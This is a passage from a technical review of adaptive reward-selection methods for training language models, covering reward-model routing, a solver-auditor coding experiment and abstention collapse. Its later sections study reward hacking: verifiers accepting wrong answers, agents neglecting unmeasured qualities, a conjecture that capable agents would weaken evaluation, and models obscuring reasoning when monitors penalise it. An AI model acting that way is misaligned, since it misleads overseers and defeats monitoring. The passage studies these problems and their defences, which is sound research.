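Because the controller's payoff is the negative of the training loss, it favours reward models whose rankings the language model learns easily. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these are likely to be informative, since a language model can already partly distinguish good answers from bad. But the same payoff also favours reward models whose rankings reflect the language model's existing errors.

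Two of the LASeR experiments show that the controller can cope with some poor signals. In one, adding random noise to the reward models' scores lowered accuracy by 0.55 points for LASeR and 1.6 points for using the reward models in rotation, at one noise level. In the other, the arms were automatic measures of reasoning quality. When measures that correlate poorly with human judgement were added, LASeR lost 0.13 points and rotation lost 2.15. Inconsistent or uninformative rankings are hard to learn, so they show up in the training loss. Neither experiment tests a reward model that is consistently wrong.

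When Nguyen and colleagues changed the payoff to the accuracy of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, overall accuracy fell to 73.87%, below random selection. This payoff should be closer to principal value, but it may be too coarse to work well, since a pair with two right or two wrong answers contributes nothing. The result also raises the possibility that LASeR's gain does not come from finding the most accurate reward model.

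Wu and Lu (2025) tested this more directly in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, measuring how often the selected reward model agreed with human preferences on 2,939 pairs of answers. Picking among four reward models at random gave 84.5% agreement. A Thompson-sampling controller with training loss as its feedback reached 85.7%, while always using the best single reward model would have given 87.7%. The training loss therefore carried some information about accuracy, but the controller achieved only about two fifths of the improvement over random choice that the best single model would have given.

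Wu and Lu's own method, BayesianRouter, adds a small model that is trained beforehand on about 50,000 human-labelled pairs to learn which reward model to trust for which kind of answer. A Thompson-sampling controller starts from this model's estimates and chooses a reward model for each pair during training. In the agreement test, this raised agreement to 88.2%, but the starting estimates alone, with no learning during training, already gave 87.9%.

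Wu and Lu also retested LASeR with a different Llama-3 model and four different reward models, on three sets of chat prompts and two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. LASeR did slightly better than random selection on four of the five and worse by one question on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. It did worse than the best single reward model on all five. They found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches, and suspect that it had too few observations for each reward model and that the batches were too similar to tell apart.

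### What remains after a random-selection control

The table lists the studies that had a random-selection control. Each row uses its own scale, so figures can be compared only within a row. The DORB figures are the single bandit's averages over six measures, and those for Wu and Lu are plain averages over their five tests. The last column gives the share of the total gain from reward training that remains after subtracting the gain from random selection.

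| Experiment | Before reward training | Average fixed reward | Best fixed reward | Random choice | Adaptive choice | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORB, question writing | 36.46 | 37.11 | 37.49 | 37.30 | 37.58 | 24% |
| LASeR, original test | 71.83 | 73.62 | 75.13 | 74.74 | 76.32 | 35% |
| LASeR, retested by Wu and Lu | 54.38 | 61.18 | 62.83 | 60.32 | 60.90 | 9% |
| BayesianRouter | 54.38 | 61.18 | 62.83 | 60.32 | 64.25 | 40% |

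In DORB and the original LASeR test, random selection did better than the average fixed reward, so mixing rewards helped even without learning. In Wu and Lu's experiments, random selection did worse than the average fixed reward on every test. Mixing also seems to have hurt on everyday chat prompts in the original LASeR study, where a GPT-4o judge preferred LASeR's answers to random selection's 78% of the time, but to the weakest fixed reward model's only 67% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a mixture is safer than a single reward, and a bandit that beats random selection may still be worse than a good fixed reward.

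Nguyen and colleagues trained the random and rotation baselines for 25 passes instead of 10 because they took longer to converge. The extra training could have helped those models or let them overfit to the reward models. Across five seeds, LASeR's scores on each of the three tests had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the random baseline. Repeating seeds also doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The three test sets have 556, 1,000 and 3,182 questions, so one model's average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. LASeR's lead of 1.58 points over random selection is about one and a half standard errors of the difference if the two results are treated as independent, though a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. The lead was larger with another language model, Mistral-7B, which scored 60.74%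 with LASeR and 58.32% with random selection.

A random control tests something different in ORSO, because each reward function trains its own policy and no policy is trained on a mixture of rewards. Choosing reward functions evenly only divides the computing among more policies. Equal training is therefore the appropriate baseline, and the 56% gain comes from allocating computing well.

A bandit can also beat random selection by using the better rewards more often, even if it doesn't time them well. To test for this, an experimenter could count how often the bandit used each reward, then repeat the run with the same counts in random order. If the shuffled run did equally well, a fixed mixture in the right proportions would be enough.

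Nguyen and colleagues came close to this test when they froze a controller that had learned on chat prompts and used it to train a new model on the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as the 76.32% when the controller learned during the run. The frozen controller could still match reward models to prompts, but this may not have mattered much either, since a version of LASeR with EXP3, which ignores the prompts, averaged 76.39%. In these tests, a good selection rule fixed in advance would have worked as well as an adaptive one.

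## Adaptive against fixed rewards for a coding model and its auditor

In the experiments on text generation and robot control, each reward steered a single learner. In the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, changing the reward profile affects both the coding model and its auditor, which also respond to each other, so a fixed profile can fail in more ways.

### The models and the baselines

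The solver and the auditor both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model. The solver reads a programming problem and writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then stays silent or writes one test that a correct program should pass but this program should fail. Agarwal and colleagues then run the program on the problem's own tests and on the auditor's test. They train on 3,609 problems from three public collections, 91% of them from APPS.

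Both models learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. The solver writes eight answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the group has no effect on training. The auditor learns the same way from eight responses to one program.

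In each of the 80 rounds, the solver trains for 75 steps and then the auditor trains for 75, both under the profile the controller picked. Agarwal and colleagues compare this adaptive run with three baselines that use the same total of 12,000 steps. Fixed-default keeps the default profile throughout. Fixed-binary uses only rewards of 0 and 1. The solver earns 1 for a correct program, and the auditor earns 1 for catching a wrong program or for writing a test that a correct program passes. Solver-only trains the solver alone for all 12,000 steps, again with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise.

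The auditor's response never changes the solver's reward in fixed-binary, so the solver's rewards are the same in fixed-binary and solver-only. Neither baseline gives the solver a reason to abstain rather than guess. Only fixed-default penalises a wrong program, and only when the auditor catches it.

Agarwal and colleagues report one training run per method. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of validation tasks but not for variation between runs. They also mention using other seeds during development, but do not report all of them.

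### Fewer wrong answers, mostly through abstention

The table gives the hallucination rate, the share of all samples that are wrong attempts. The validation figures come from 200 held-out problems with eight answers each. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, and Agarwal and colleagues used 400 of them with one answer each. They do not state exact LiveCodeBench rates for fixed-default or solver-only.

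| Model | Validation | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 61.9% | 85.25% |
| Adaptive | 28.6% | 56.75% |
| Fixed-default | 59.8% | – |
| Fixed-binary | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Solver-only | 62.2% | – |

The adaptive run cut wrong attempts by about half on the validation problems and by about a third on LiveCodeBench, while the baselines barely changed. These differences are too large to come from the sampling of tasks. On validation, only the adaptive run had a clearly positive principal value. Fixed-default stayed negative throughout and fixed-binary ended near zero, both below the 0.1 that a solver would have scored by always abstaining.

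A solver can lower its hallucination rate by solving more problems or by attempting fewer. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues made the final adaptive solver answer every validation task. It failed on 86% of the tasks where it would normally have abstained, compared with 58% of all tasks. Its abstentions were therefore selective, since random abstention would have produced the same failure rate on both.

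These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the solver abstained. If b is the share of abstentions, and few answers were cut off, then 0.86b + 0.286 = 0.58, so b is about 0.34. Out of 100 samples, the solver got about 37 right and 29 wrong, and abstained on 34. If it had answered those 34, it would have got about 5 right and 29 wrong.

The solver could therefore solve about 42% of the problems when it had to answer, while the starting model got at most 38% right. Of the 33-point fall in the hallucination rate, about 29 points came from abstention and only about 4 from better programming. Abstention also accounts for most of the rise in the attempted pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, which Agarwal and colleagues cite as evidence of stronger generalisation. By this estimate, the final solver's rate was about 57%, but only 42% when it could not choose which problems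 to attempt.

On LiveCodeBench, when the solver was forced to answer, it failed on 99% of the tasks where it would have abstained and on 85% of all tasks. The same calculation gives an abstention rate of about 29%. The solver was almost always right to abstain, but it should have done so more often, because roughly four in five of its remaining attempts were wrong.

Despite making fewer errors, the adaptive pair had a lower principal value on LiveCodeBench than the starting model, fixed-binary and solver-only. It also solved fewer problems overall than fixed-binary. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower value to frequent abstention on an unfamiliar mix of problems and suggest recalibrating the values or continuing to train on the new problems.

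Abstention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The solver would have got only 1% of the abstained tasks right. By the principal's table of values, abstaining on them is worse than answering only if the auditor would have caught more than about 73% of the resulting errors. If the auditors caught fewer than that, the adaptive pair's auditor must have done worse than the auditors it was compared with, by missing more errors or flagging more correct programs. The published LiveCodeBench comparison does not include the separate catch rates needed to settle this.

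### What happened to the auditors

When Agarwal and colleagues tested the pair after 46 rounds under the fixed default profile, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time and the principal value was −0.166. On LiveCodeBench, the final pair scored −0.7475. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the silence to the mechanism behind the paradox of penalties, in which the solver improves and makes fewer errors, so auditing is no longer worthwhile.

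However, errors were common. With a silent auditor, a solver that was right 42% of the time and wrong 58% of the time would score −0.166. More than half of the validation programs still had errors that the auditor could have caught.

The penalty for a failed test is a more likely cause. Under the default profile, an auditor that stays silent receives 0 when the program is wrong and 0.05 when it is correct. If it writes a test, it receives 1 for catching the error, −0.15 for a valid test that misses the error, and −2 for an invalid test. If 10% of its tests are invalid, even an auditor that knows a program is wrong gains from writing a test only if its valid tests catch the error more than 32% of the time. Under the profile meant to discourage false positives, a miss has no penalty and an invalid test receives −1, which lowers this threshold to 15%. Three of the eight profiles have much lower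 penalties for invalid tests than the default, which may have helped to keep the auditor working in the adaptive run.

Silence is also hard to unlearn. An auditor that is silent 99.7% of the time produces eight silent responses to about 98% of programs. All eight earn the same reward, so the auditor learns nothing from them under GRPO.

The fixed-binary auditor stayed active because it never earned anything by staying silent, while a test could earn 1 whether the program was right or wrong. With about 61% of samples wrong, it must have caught at least a quarter of the errors to bring the principal value up to about zero. This simple fixed reward kept oversight going for the whole run, so a principal does not need adaptive rewards just to keep an auditor active.

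In the adaptive run, the auditor caught fewer wrong programs in total than in the fixed-binary run, partly because the solver submitted fewer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the adaptive run's gain came mainly from the solver. They tested this by pairing eight versions of the solver, saved at different points in training, with eight versions of the auditor. The table shows the principal value for the earliest and latest versions.

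| | Auditor at start | Auditor at end |
|---|---|---|
| Solver at start | −0.053 | 0.085 |
| Solver at end | 0.176 | 0.213 |

Replacing only the starting solver with the trained one raises the value by 0.229, and replacing only the starting auditor raises it by 0.138. Once the solver is trained, the trained auditor adds just 0.037, because the trained solver leaves fewer errors to catch. Based on the shares estimated above, the trained solver would score about 0.12 without an auditor, and the starting solver would score about −0.24.

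Most of the auditor's improvement came early. Averaged over all eight solvers, the value rose from 0.043 with the starting auditor to 0.161 with the auditor from round 11, and ended at 0.173. The controller begins by applying each of the eight profiles once, so by round 11 it had chosen only three or four itself. The solver's average improved only after round 11, rising from 0.048 to 0.242.

The best of the 64 pairs combined the final solver with the auditor from round 22 and scored 0.286. Each score comes from only 200 tasks with two answers each and has a standard error of nearly 0.05, so the highest of 64 is partly luck.

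Agarwal and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter solver with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor. That pair reached 0.17, which they take as a hopeful sign for weaker models overseeing stronger ones. But the final solver from the main run scored 0.176 with an auditor that had hardly trained. Without its own comparison with an untrained auditor, the new run doesn't show that the small auditor contributed anything.

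In another test, the solver saw the auditor's feedback and could revise its program. The fixed-binary pair corrected 15 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones. The adaptive pair corrected 10 and broke 13, although its first attempts were the most accurate. The fixed reward did better on this measure of oversight.

### How much credit the controller deserves

The adaptive run differed from the baselines in both its menu of rewards and its method of choosing among them. The controller rotated almost evenly through its menu. At the end of the run, it was most likely to choose the medium-abstention profile next, with a probability of about 17%, even though that profile had the lowest estimated value of the eight.

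The estimates also do not measure what a profile would achieve if the principal kept it. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the default profile for a whole run, the principal value stayed negative, even though the controller's final estimate for that profile was 0.271, third of the eight. They cite this ranking as evidence that fixed-default is a strong baseline, but the controller had been measuring models shaped by all eight profiles, and one more round under any profile changed those models little.

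A reader raised this problem with Elad Hazan, one of the four researchers, in an online discussion of the work. Hazan had described the default as the profile the bandit used most. The reader asked why that made it a good baseline when the controller keeps switching, and proposed comparing it with the weighted average of the profiles. Hazan agreed that the average was worth testing but did not expect it to change the results. He argued that if the average did well, this would still support the method, because a principal could not find the right average without running the bandit.

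The published counts weaken both of Hazan's points. The controller used the default profile 9 times, the second fewest of any profile. It used all profiles about equally, so a plain average of the menu, which takes no training to find, is close to the average weighted by use. The table, calculated from the published rewards, compares the plain average with the baselines. Its last column again assumes that the auditor flags nothing.

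| Rewards | For abstaining | For an uncaught error | Attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight profiles | 0.169 | 0.0125 | 16% |
| Fixed-default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Fixed-binary and solver-only | 0 | 0 | 0% |

For the average, the threshold is (0.169 − 0.0125)/(1 − 0.0125), or about 16%. Under all three baselines, a solver has no reason to abstain once auditing stops. The menu gave the adaptive solver an incentive to abstain that the baselines lacked, whichever profiles the controller preferred. The solver's behaviour is consistent with the 16% threshold, since it would have succeeded on only 14% of the validation tasks where it abstained.

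Hazan's reply would be stronger if the controller had clearly favoured some profiles, because a developer could not then have known the right weights in advance. Even then, the two missing comparisons, with a fixed average and with random switching, would be needed to find out whether those weights mattered.

### How a small reward for abstaining can silence a solver

The obvious fixed alternative is to give the solver a small reward for abstaining. Agarwal and colleagues tried this in a further solver-only run, with a reward of 0.1. The final solver abstained on 97.5% of validation samples, answered 1.5% correctly and got 1% wrong. On LiveCodeBench it abstained on all 400 tasks. This made it useless, even though its hallucination rate was far lower than the adaptive solver's.

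A solver that maximised this reward would abstain only when its chance of success was below 10%. The starting solver was right on up to 38% of samples, so it should have kept answering many of them. GRPO's rescaling may explain why it did not.

- If the other seven are all wrong, the abstention is 0.1 better than the rest. After GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65.
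- If four of the seven are right, the abstention is worse than average. The standard deviation is now large, and its advantage is only −0.84.

A hopeless problem therefore encourages abstention about three times as strongly as a solvable one discourages it. The same weights control abstention on all problems, so learning to abstain on hopeless problems also makes the solver abstain on solvable ones. The imbalance would do little harm if the solver learned separately for each problem.

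*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens as abstention becomes common. In a group with seven abstentions and one attempt, GRPO gives the attempt an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the original rewards were. The solver then gains from attempting a problem only if it succeeds more than 50% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. In the coding experiment, the success rate on the average problem is below 50%. Once all eight answers are abstentions, training on that problem stops.

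The same study proves that abstention can also spread under simpler training methods that don't rescale rewards. For that to happen, answering every prompt must earn less reward on average than abstaining, the model must be able to abstain, and its decision whether to abstain must depend on features shared between prompts. The first condition probably does not hold for the coding run, where an attempt needed only a 10% chance of success, so rescaling is the more likely cause there.

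Che and colleagues show why the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can fail to prevent such a collapse. If the model answers with probability p, the reward signal and the penalty's pull towards the original model both contain the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001. Both are therefore weak when the model rarely answers, so it can stay silent for a long time. Adding this penalty to the coding experiment might not have helped.

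Che and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard short factual questions, using a method without GRPO's rescaling. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they made the model answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had taught the model to stay silent on easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

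Their remedy removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and its reward is higher the closer that confidence is to the truth. After training, the developer sets the confidence threshold for giving an answer. In the three smaller runs, the share of questions answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. This method uses a fixed reward and no outer loop, so it is a natural baseline for the coding experiment.

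Collapse also depends on how the model starts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value for a refusal. The table shows the results of this training alone and of the same training after the model had first learned to search from worked examples.

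| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| After examples | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

Without the worked examples, the model refused everything at an abstention reward of only 0.05, but with them it did not do so even at 0.80. A model that has not yet learned to search fails most of the time, so refusing looks better before it has had a chance to improve. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, so a fixed abstention reward can work.

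Zhang and colleagues also tested a changing reward that needs no bandit. They first estimate how often the model can answer each question, and give a smaller reward for refusing questions it can usually answer. If the model refuses more often than those estimates predict, the reward for refusing falls. For example, if refusing normally earns 0.17 and the expected refusal rate is 20%, a model that refuses 60% of the batch gets −0.42 for refusing, which is less than it gets for a wrong answer. With this method and the worked examples, the model got 52.9% of questions right, refused 19.2%, and was correct on 66.2% of those it answered. Both accuracy figures are higher than with the fixed reward of 0.20. When trained directly, the model refused 24.6% of questions instead of collapsing.

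*KARL* (2026) adapts the reward in a similar way, using the model's success rate within each group of answers to estimate its knowledge. Training first lets the model explore what it can answer, then turns wrong answers into abstentions. Both methods adjust the reward directly to the model's abilities, while the coding experiment's controller receives only one number per round.

Rotating the reward profiles may have protected the coding solver from collapse without any such information. Suppose the solver always gets a problem wrong and the auditor never catches the error. In four of the eight profiles, used for 39 rounds in total, abstaining earns more than the uncaught error. In the lenient profile, used for 11 rounds, the error earns more. In the other three, used for 30 rounds in total, the two earn the same, so the solver learns nothing from the problem. Because GRPO rescales rewards,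 which option earns more matters more than by how much.

The last two groups of profiles also resist collapse. When seven of eight answers are abstentions, all four of these profiles reward the eighth if it is a correct program, and none discourages it if it is a wrong program that the auditor misses. In about half of the 80 rounds, the rewards therefore encouraged a solver that had nearly stopped answering to try again, as long as the auditor did not catch too many of its errors. The solver-only run with an abstention reward had no such rounds.

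For this reason, the two missing comparisons could give different results. A fixed profile with the average rewards gives 0.169 for abstaining and 0.0125 for an uncaught error, so every round would push the solver to abstain on hopeless problems. Once abstention became common, the threshold would rise from 16% to 50%, and the solver might collapse. Random switching would still include rounds that push the solver to attempt those problems. If it matched the adaptive run, the improvement would come from the menu and the switching, not from the bandit's estimates.

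## What goes wrong when the feedback signal becomes the target

An adaptive method contains two optimisers. The agent changes its behaviour to raise its reward, and the controller changes the rewards to raise the measured principal value. Each can exploit errors in its own signal. The agent does this through reward hacking, raising its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The controller does something similar when it picks a reward scheme because measurement error makes the scheme look better than it is.

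The two problems reinforce each other when one faulty test supplies both signals. In this invented example, some wrong programs pass the tests.

| Profile | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |

Profile A is better, but a controller that tests 20 programs per profile will pick B about three times in four. With 1,000 programs per profile, it will pick B almost every time. The larger sample reduces the noise that sometimes led the controller to A, but it doesn't reduce the bias toward B. The agent then trains for longer under B, which produces more false passes.

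These failures can occur without planning, unlike manipulation by an agent that hides its preferences. They can also occur without a shared test. For instance, LASeR's loss-based feedback can favour a reward model that repeats the language model's own mistakes.

### Luck in the controller's choice

A controller can mislead its principal even when its measurements are unbiased. Suppose eight schemes are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of eight independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.42 standard errors above zero, so the best-looking scheme appears about 0.07 better than it is. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win. This overestimate grows with the number of schemes, from about 0.03 for two to about 0.12 for 96.

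If the schemes are equal, picking the wrong one does no harm, but the principal will believe in an improvement that does not exist. If they differ slightly, most of the apparent lead is still luck. For example, if their true values have a standard deviation of 0.02, the leader's measured value will be about 0.077 above the average scheme, but only about 0.011 of that is real. Measuring the leader again tends to bring its average back down, so a controller that keeps choosing the leader corrects part of the error.

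This correction is incomplete if the controller always uses the same validation tasks. Repeated sampling averages out the variation in a model's answers, but a particular set of tasks may happen to favor one scheme. Suppose the resulting error in each scheme's score has a standard deviation of 0.02, and there are eight equally good schemes. The leader's score will then be about 0.03 too high, however many answers the controller collects for each task. Only using more tasks, or different ones, reduces this error.

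The controller can overfit to the validation set even if no model trains on it, because its choice of rewards passes information about the validation tasks to the models. In the coding experiment, 80 choices among eight profiles could carry at most 240 bits of this information. They probably carried far less, because the controller rotated through the profiles almost evenly. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain much of that run's improvement. The risk is greater if the controller favors some profiles more strongly, or if developers also use the validation score to choose settings and decide when to stop.

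### More accepted answers, fewer correct ones

The agent usually has far more opportunity than the controller to exploit errors, because it learns from every training step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic verifier decides which answers earn a reward. The paper's verifier never changes. It accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks.

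Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.60 to 0.80 and q from 0.30 to 0.50, the reward rises by a third while correct answers fall from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The verifier rewards hacks and correct answers equally, so the change in q depends on how the agent generalises. Moya and colleagues identify two influences. "Hack bias" arises because hacks are among the rewarded answers, so training reinforces them, more strongly as their share grows. "Leakage" arises when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, making hacks less likely relative to correct answers.

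For an agent with a separate parameter for each of the three types of answer, the log-odds that an accepted answer is a hack change at a rate of p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so hacks' share of accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half. Real models use the same parameters for many kinds of answer, so hacks can spread from a smaller starting share. In a simulation with shared features, correctness rose along with reward when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

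Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. It had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacking was very likely in this set-up because the model's initial training had included as many hacks as correct answers. The result shows how far the verifier's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

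They then prove that the problem cannot, in general, be detected from the training record. The record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, but it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. An alarm based on the record alone therefore goes off equally often with or without hacks. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

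The proof assumes that any combination of the accepted answers could be wrong. Developers usually have extra information about correctness. For example, they may recognise a copied hint as a cheat. But a bandit controller that scores schemes with the same verifier adds no such information, however many schemes it tries.

### When the evaluation leaves something out

A verifier can also be accurate about everything it checks and still ignore part of what the principal wants. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this makes reward hacking unavoidable. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. The principal gives each quality a weight w, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a reward weight r. The agent acts as if its own weights were

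- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

The agent has partly absorbed the principal's goals, and λ here is the degree to which the evaluation drives it instead. Unmeasured qualities lose weight relative to measured ones, so the agent neglects them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had reached the same conclusion about employees in 1991.

For example, suppose a principal cares equally about a program's test results and its maintainability, but measures only the test results. Let λ be 0.5, let the total effort be 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting the effort evenly is best and gives a total quality of 1.414.

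| Reward weight on test results | Test results | Ease of maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.768 | 0.640 | 1.408 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.196 | 1.177 |

A controller that measured only test results would choose the largest weight, which gives the worst total. One that also measured ease of maintenance, even noisily, could learn to choose the smallest weight. The example also shows that an inevitable loss can be small, since the loss at the smallest weight is under 1%.

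Wang and Huang present their result as following from a few almost undeniable axioms, including that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. But the result also depends on their assumption that the evaluation gives unmeasured qualities no weight. If there are two qualities and the evaluation is a single score equal to their sum, it has fewer dimensions than quality, yet an agent that maximised it would split its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang object that a single score leaves all other directions of quality uncontrolled, but a principal who cares only about the sum does not need to control them. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than whether the agent can raise the score without raising the value to the principal. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

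Their second theorem concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities for 10 tools but only 10% for 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without limit as agents gain tools. Falling coverage alone does not imply this, because most of the new interactions may matter little to the principal. They report no experiments but suggest giving one model progressively more tools and measuring whether the qualities outside the evaluation get worse.

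They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start trying to make its work harder to evaluate. Better measurement would then be less effective, because the agent could respond by weakening it.

### Penalising the evidence

A penalty can also make reward hacking harder to detect. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) cite earlier research in which penalising what such a monitor found could lead the model to obscure its reasoning without stopping the hacking. They add that the same may happen when the monitor reads only the final output.

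A controller that counts hacks by searching the model's reasoning could then record an improvement and favour the penalty, even if the model hacks as often as before. A developer can reduce this risk by never penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. This means giving up an easily obtained training signal to keep the reasoning as a source of evidence.

### Testing on tasks the controller has never used

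The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to measure the final models again on fresh tasks. The errors in the new measurement are unrelated to the controller's choices, so they do not systematically favour the winner. In the earlier example, 200 tasks with eight answers each gave a standard error of about 0.04. A fresh set of that size could confirm an improvement of 0.3 but not one of 0.02. Once the developers use the result to revise their method, the set is no longer fresh for the next test.

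A final test corrects the estimate but not the choice of scheme. The controller could protect the choice as well by drawing new tasks in every round, but it would lose the precision that comes from reusing tasks. To make up for this, it would need nearly nine times as many tasks as in the best case described earlier.

New tasks can also show that an improvement does not carry over, as LiveCodeBench did for the adaptive coding pair's principal value. But they do not help when the verifier is faulty. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, the verifier accepted almost everything even though the test prompts were new to the model.

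### Reviewing accepted answers at random

Independent checks on accepted answers can reveal the verifier's errors directly. In the digit experiment, about 98% of accepted answers were wrong, so a handful of random checks would have exposed the problem. Rare hacks take more checks to find. If 1% of accepted answers are hacks, a reviewer needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

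Correcting the agent's behaviour takes many more reviews than detecting a problem. Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers to see whether they are correct, then use the results to calculate a change in the model's weights that makes the audited hacks less likely. They remove the part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so at a given acceptance rate, fewer hacks means more correct answers. The final model was correct on 97.2% of test prompts when they audited every accepted answer, and on 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

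The theorem behind this method assumes that the audits are accurate and cover all the hacks the agent produces. The experiment suggests that partial coverage can be enough, but its prompts offered one obvious hack, copying the hint. Learning to avoid some copied hints probably helps the agent avoid the rest, but audits of one hack may not help against a very different one. The number of audits required is also a serious limit, since a run with a million accepted answers would need about 250,000 at that rate.

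A controller can work with fewer, because it needs only an average for each scheme, not a correction for every training step. The hidden random reviews in Agarwal and colleagues' screening protocol could supply this average.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A principal can also give less weight to rewards it has reason to doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures doubt by disagreement, both among five estimates of an action's value and among three simulated human raters. The agent then picks the action with the highest

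estimated value/(1 + λ × disagreement),

where λ now sets how strongly disagreement counts. If λ is 2, an action with an estimated value of 4 and a disagreement of 3 scores 0.57, so the agent prefers an undisputed action worth 1.

Singha tested this in a grid world where traps gave a reward of 4 but harmed the true objective, and a genuine goal gave 10. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the total of about 4,290 for a standard learning method. Elsewhere, the paper gives 10 and 141 visits for a grid of the same size, so the absolute numbers are unclear, but the proportional reduction is similar.

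Even when the agent avoided traps, it did not do the task well. In a separate comparison, its true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. The agent gave up misleading rewards but did not earn enough real ones to replace them.

The test also favoured the method, because Singha programmed one rater to give highly variable rewards for the traps, so disagreement between raters identified them. The method would miss a mistake that all the raters shared, and it would also discount good behaviour that they found unfamiliar.

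The formula is also flawed when values are negative, because disagreement then raises a bad action's score. An action with an estimated value of −4 and a disagreement of 3 scores −0.57, which beats an undisputed action worth −1. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. A principal who uses penalties, as in the coding experiment, could instead subtract a margin that grows with disagreement.

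The same subtraction could help a controller make its final choice. UCB1's bonus for uncertainty encourages exploration, so it has no use once the search ends. Subtracting a margin instead would make the controller less likely to pick a scheme because of a few lucky measurements.

### Monitoring during training

Another defence is a monitor that flags suspected hacks, so that the developer can penalise them or drop them from training. Wong and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, medical questions and short biographies. Each task had a known loophole, so they could check whether the monitors were right. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

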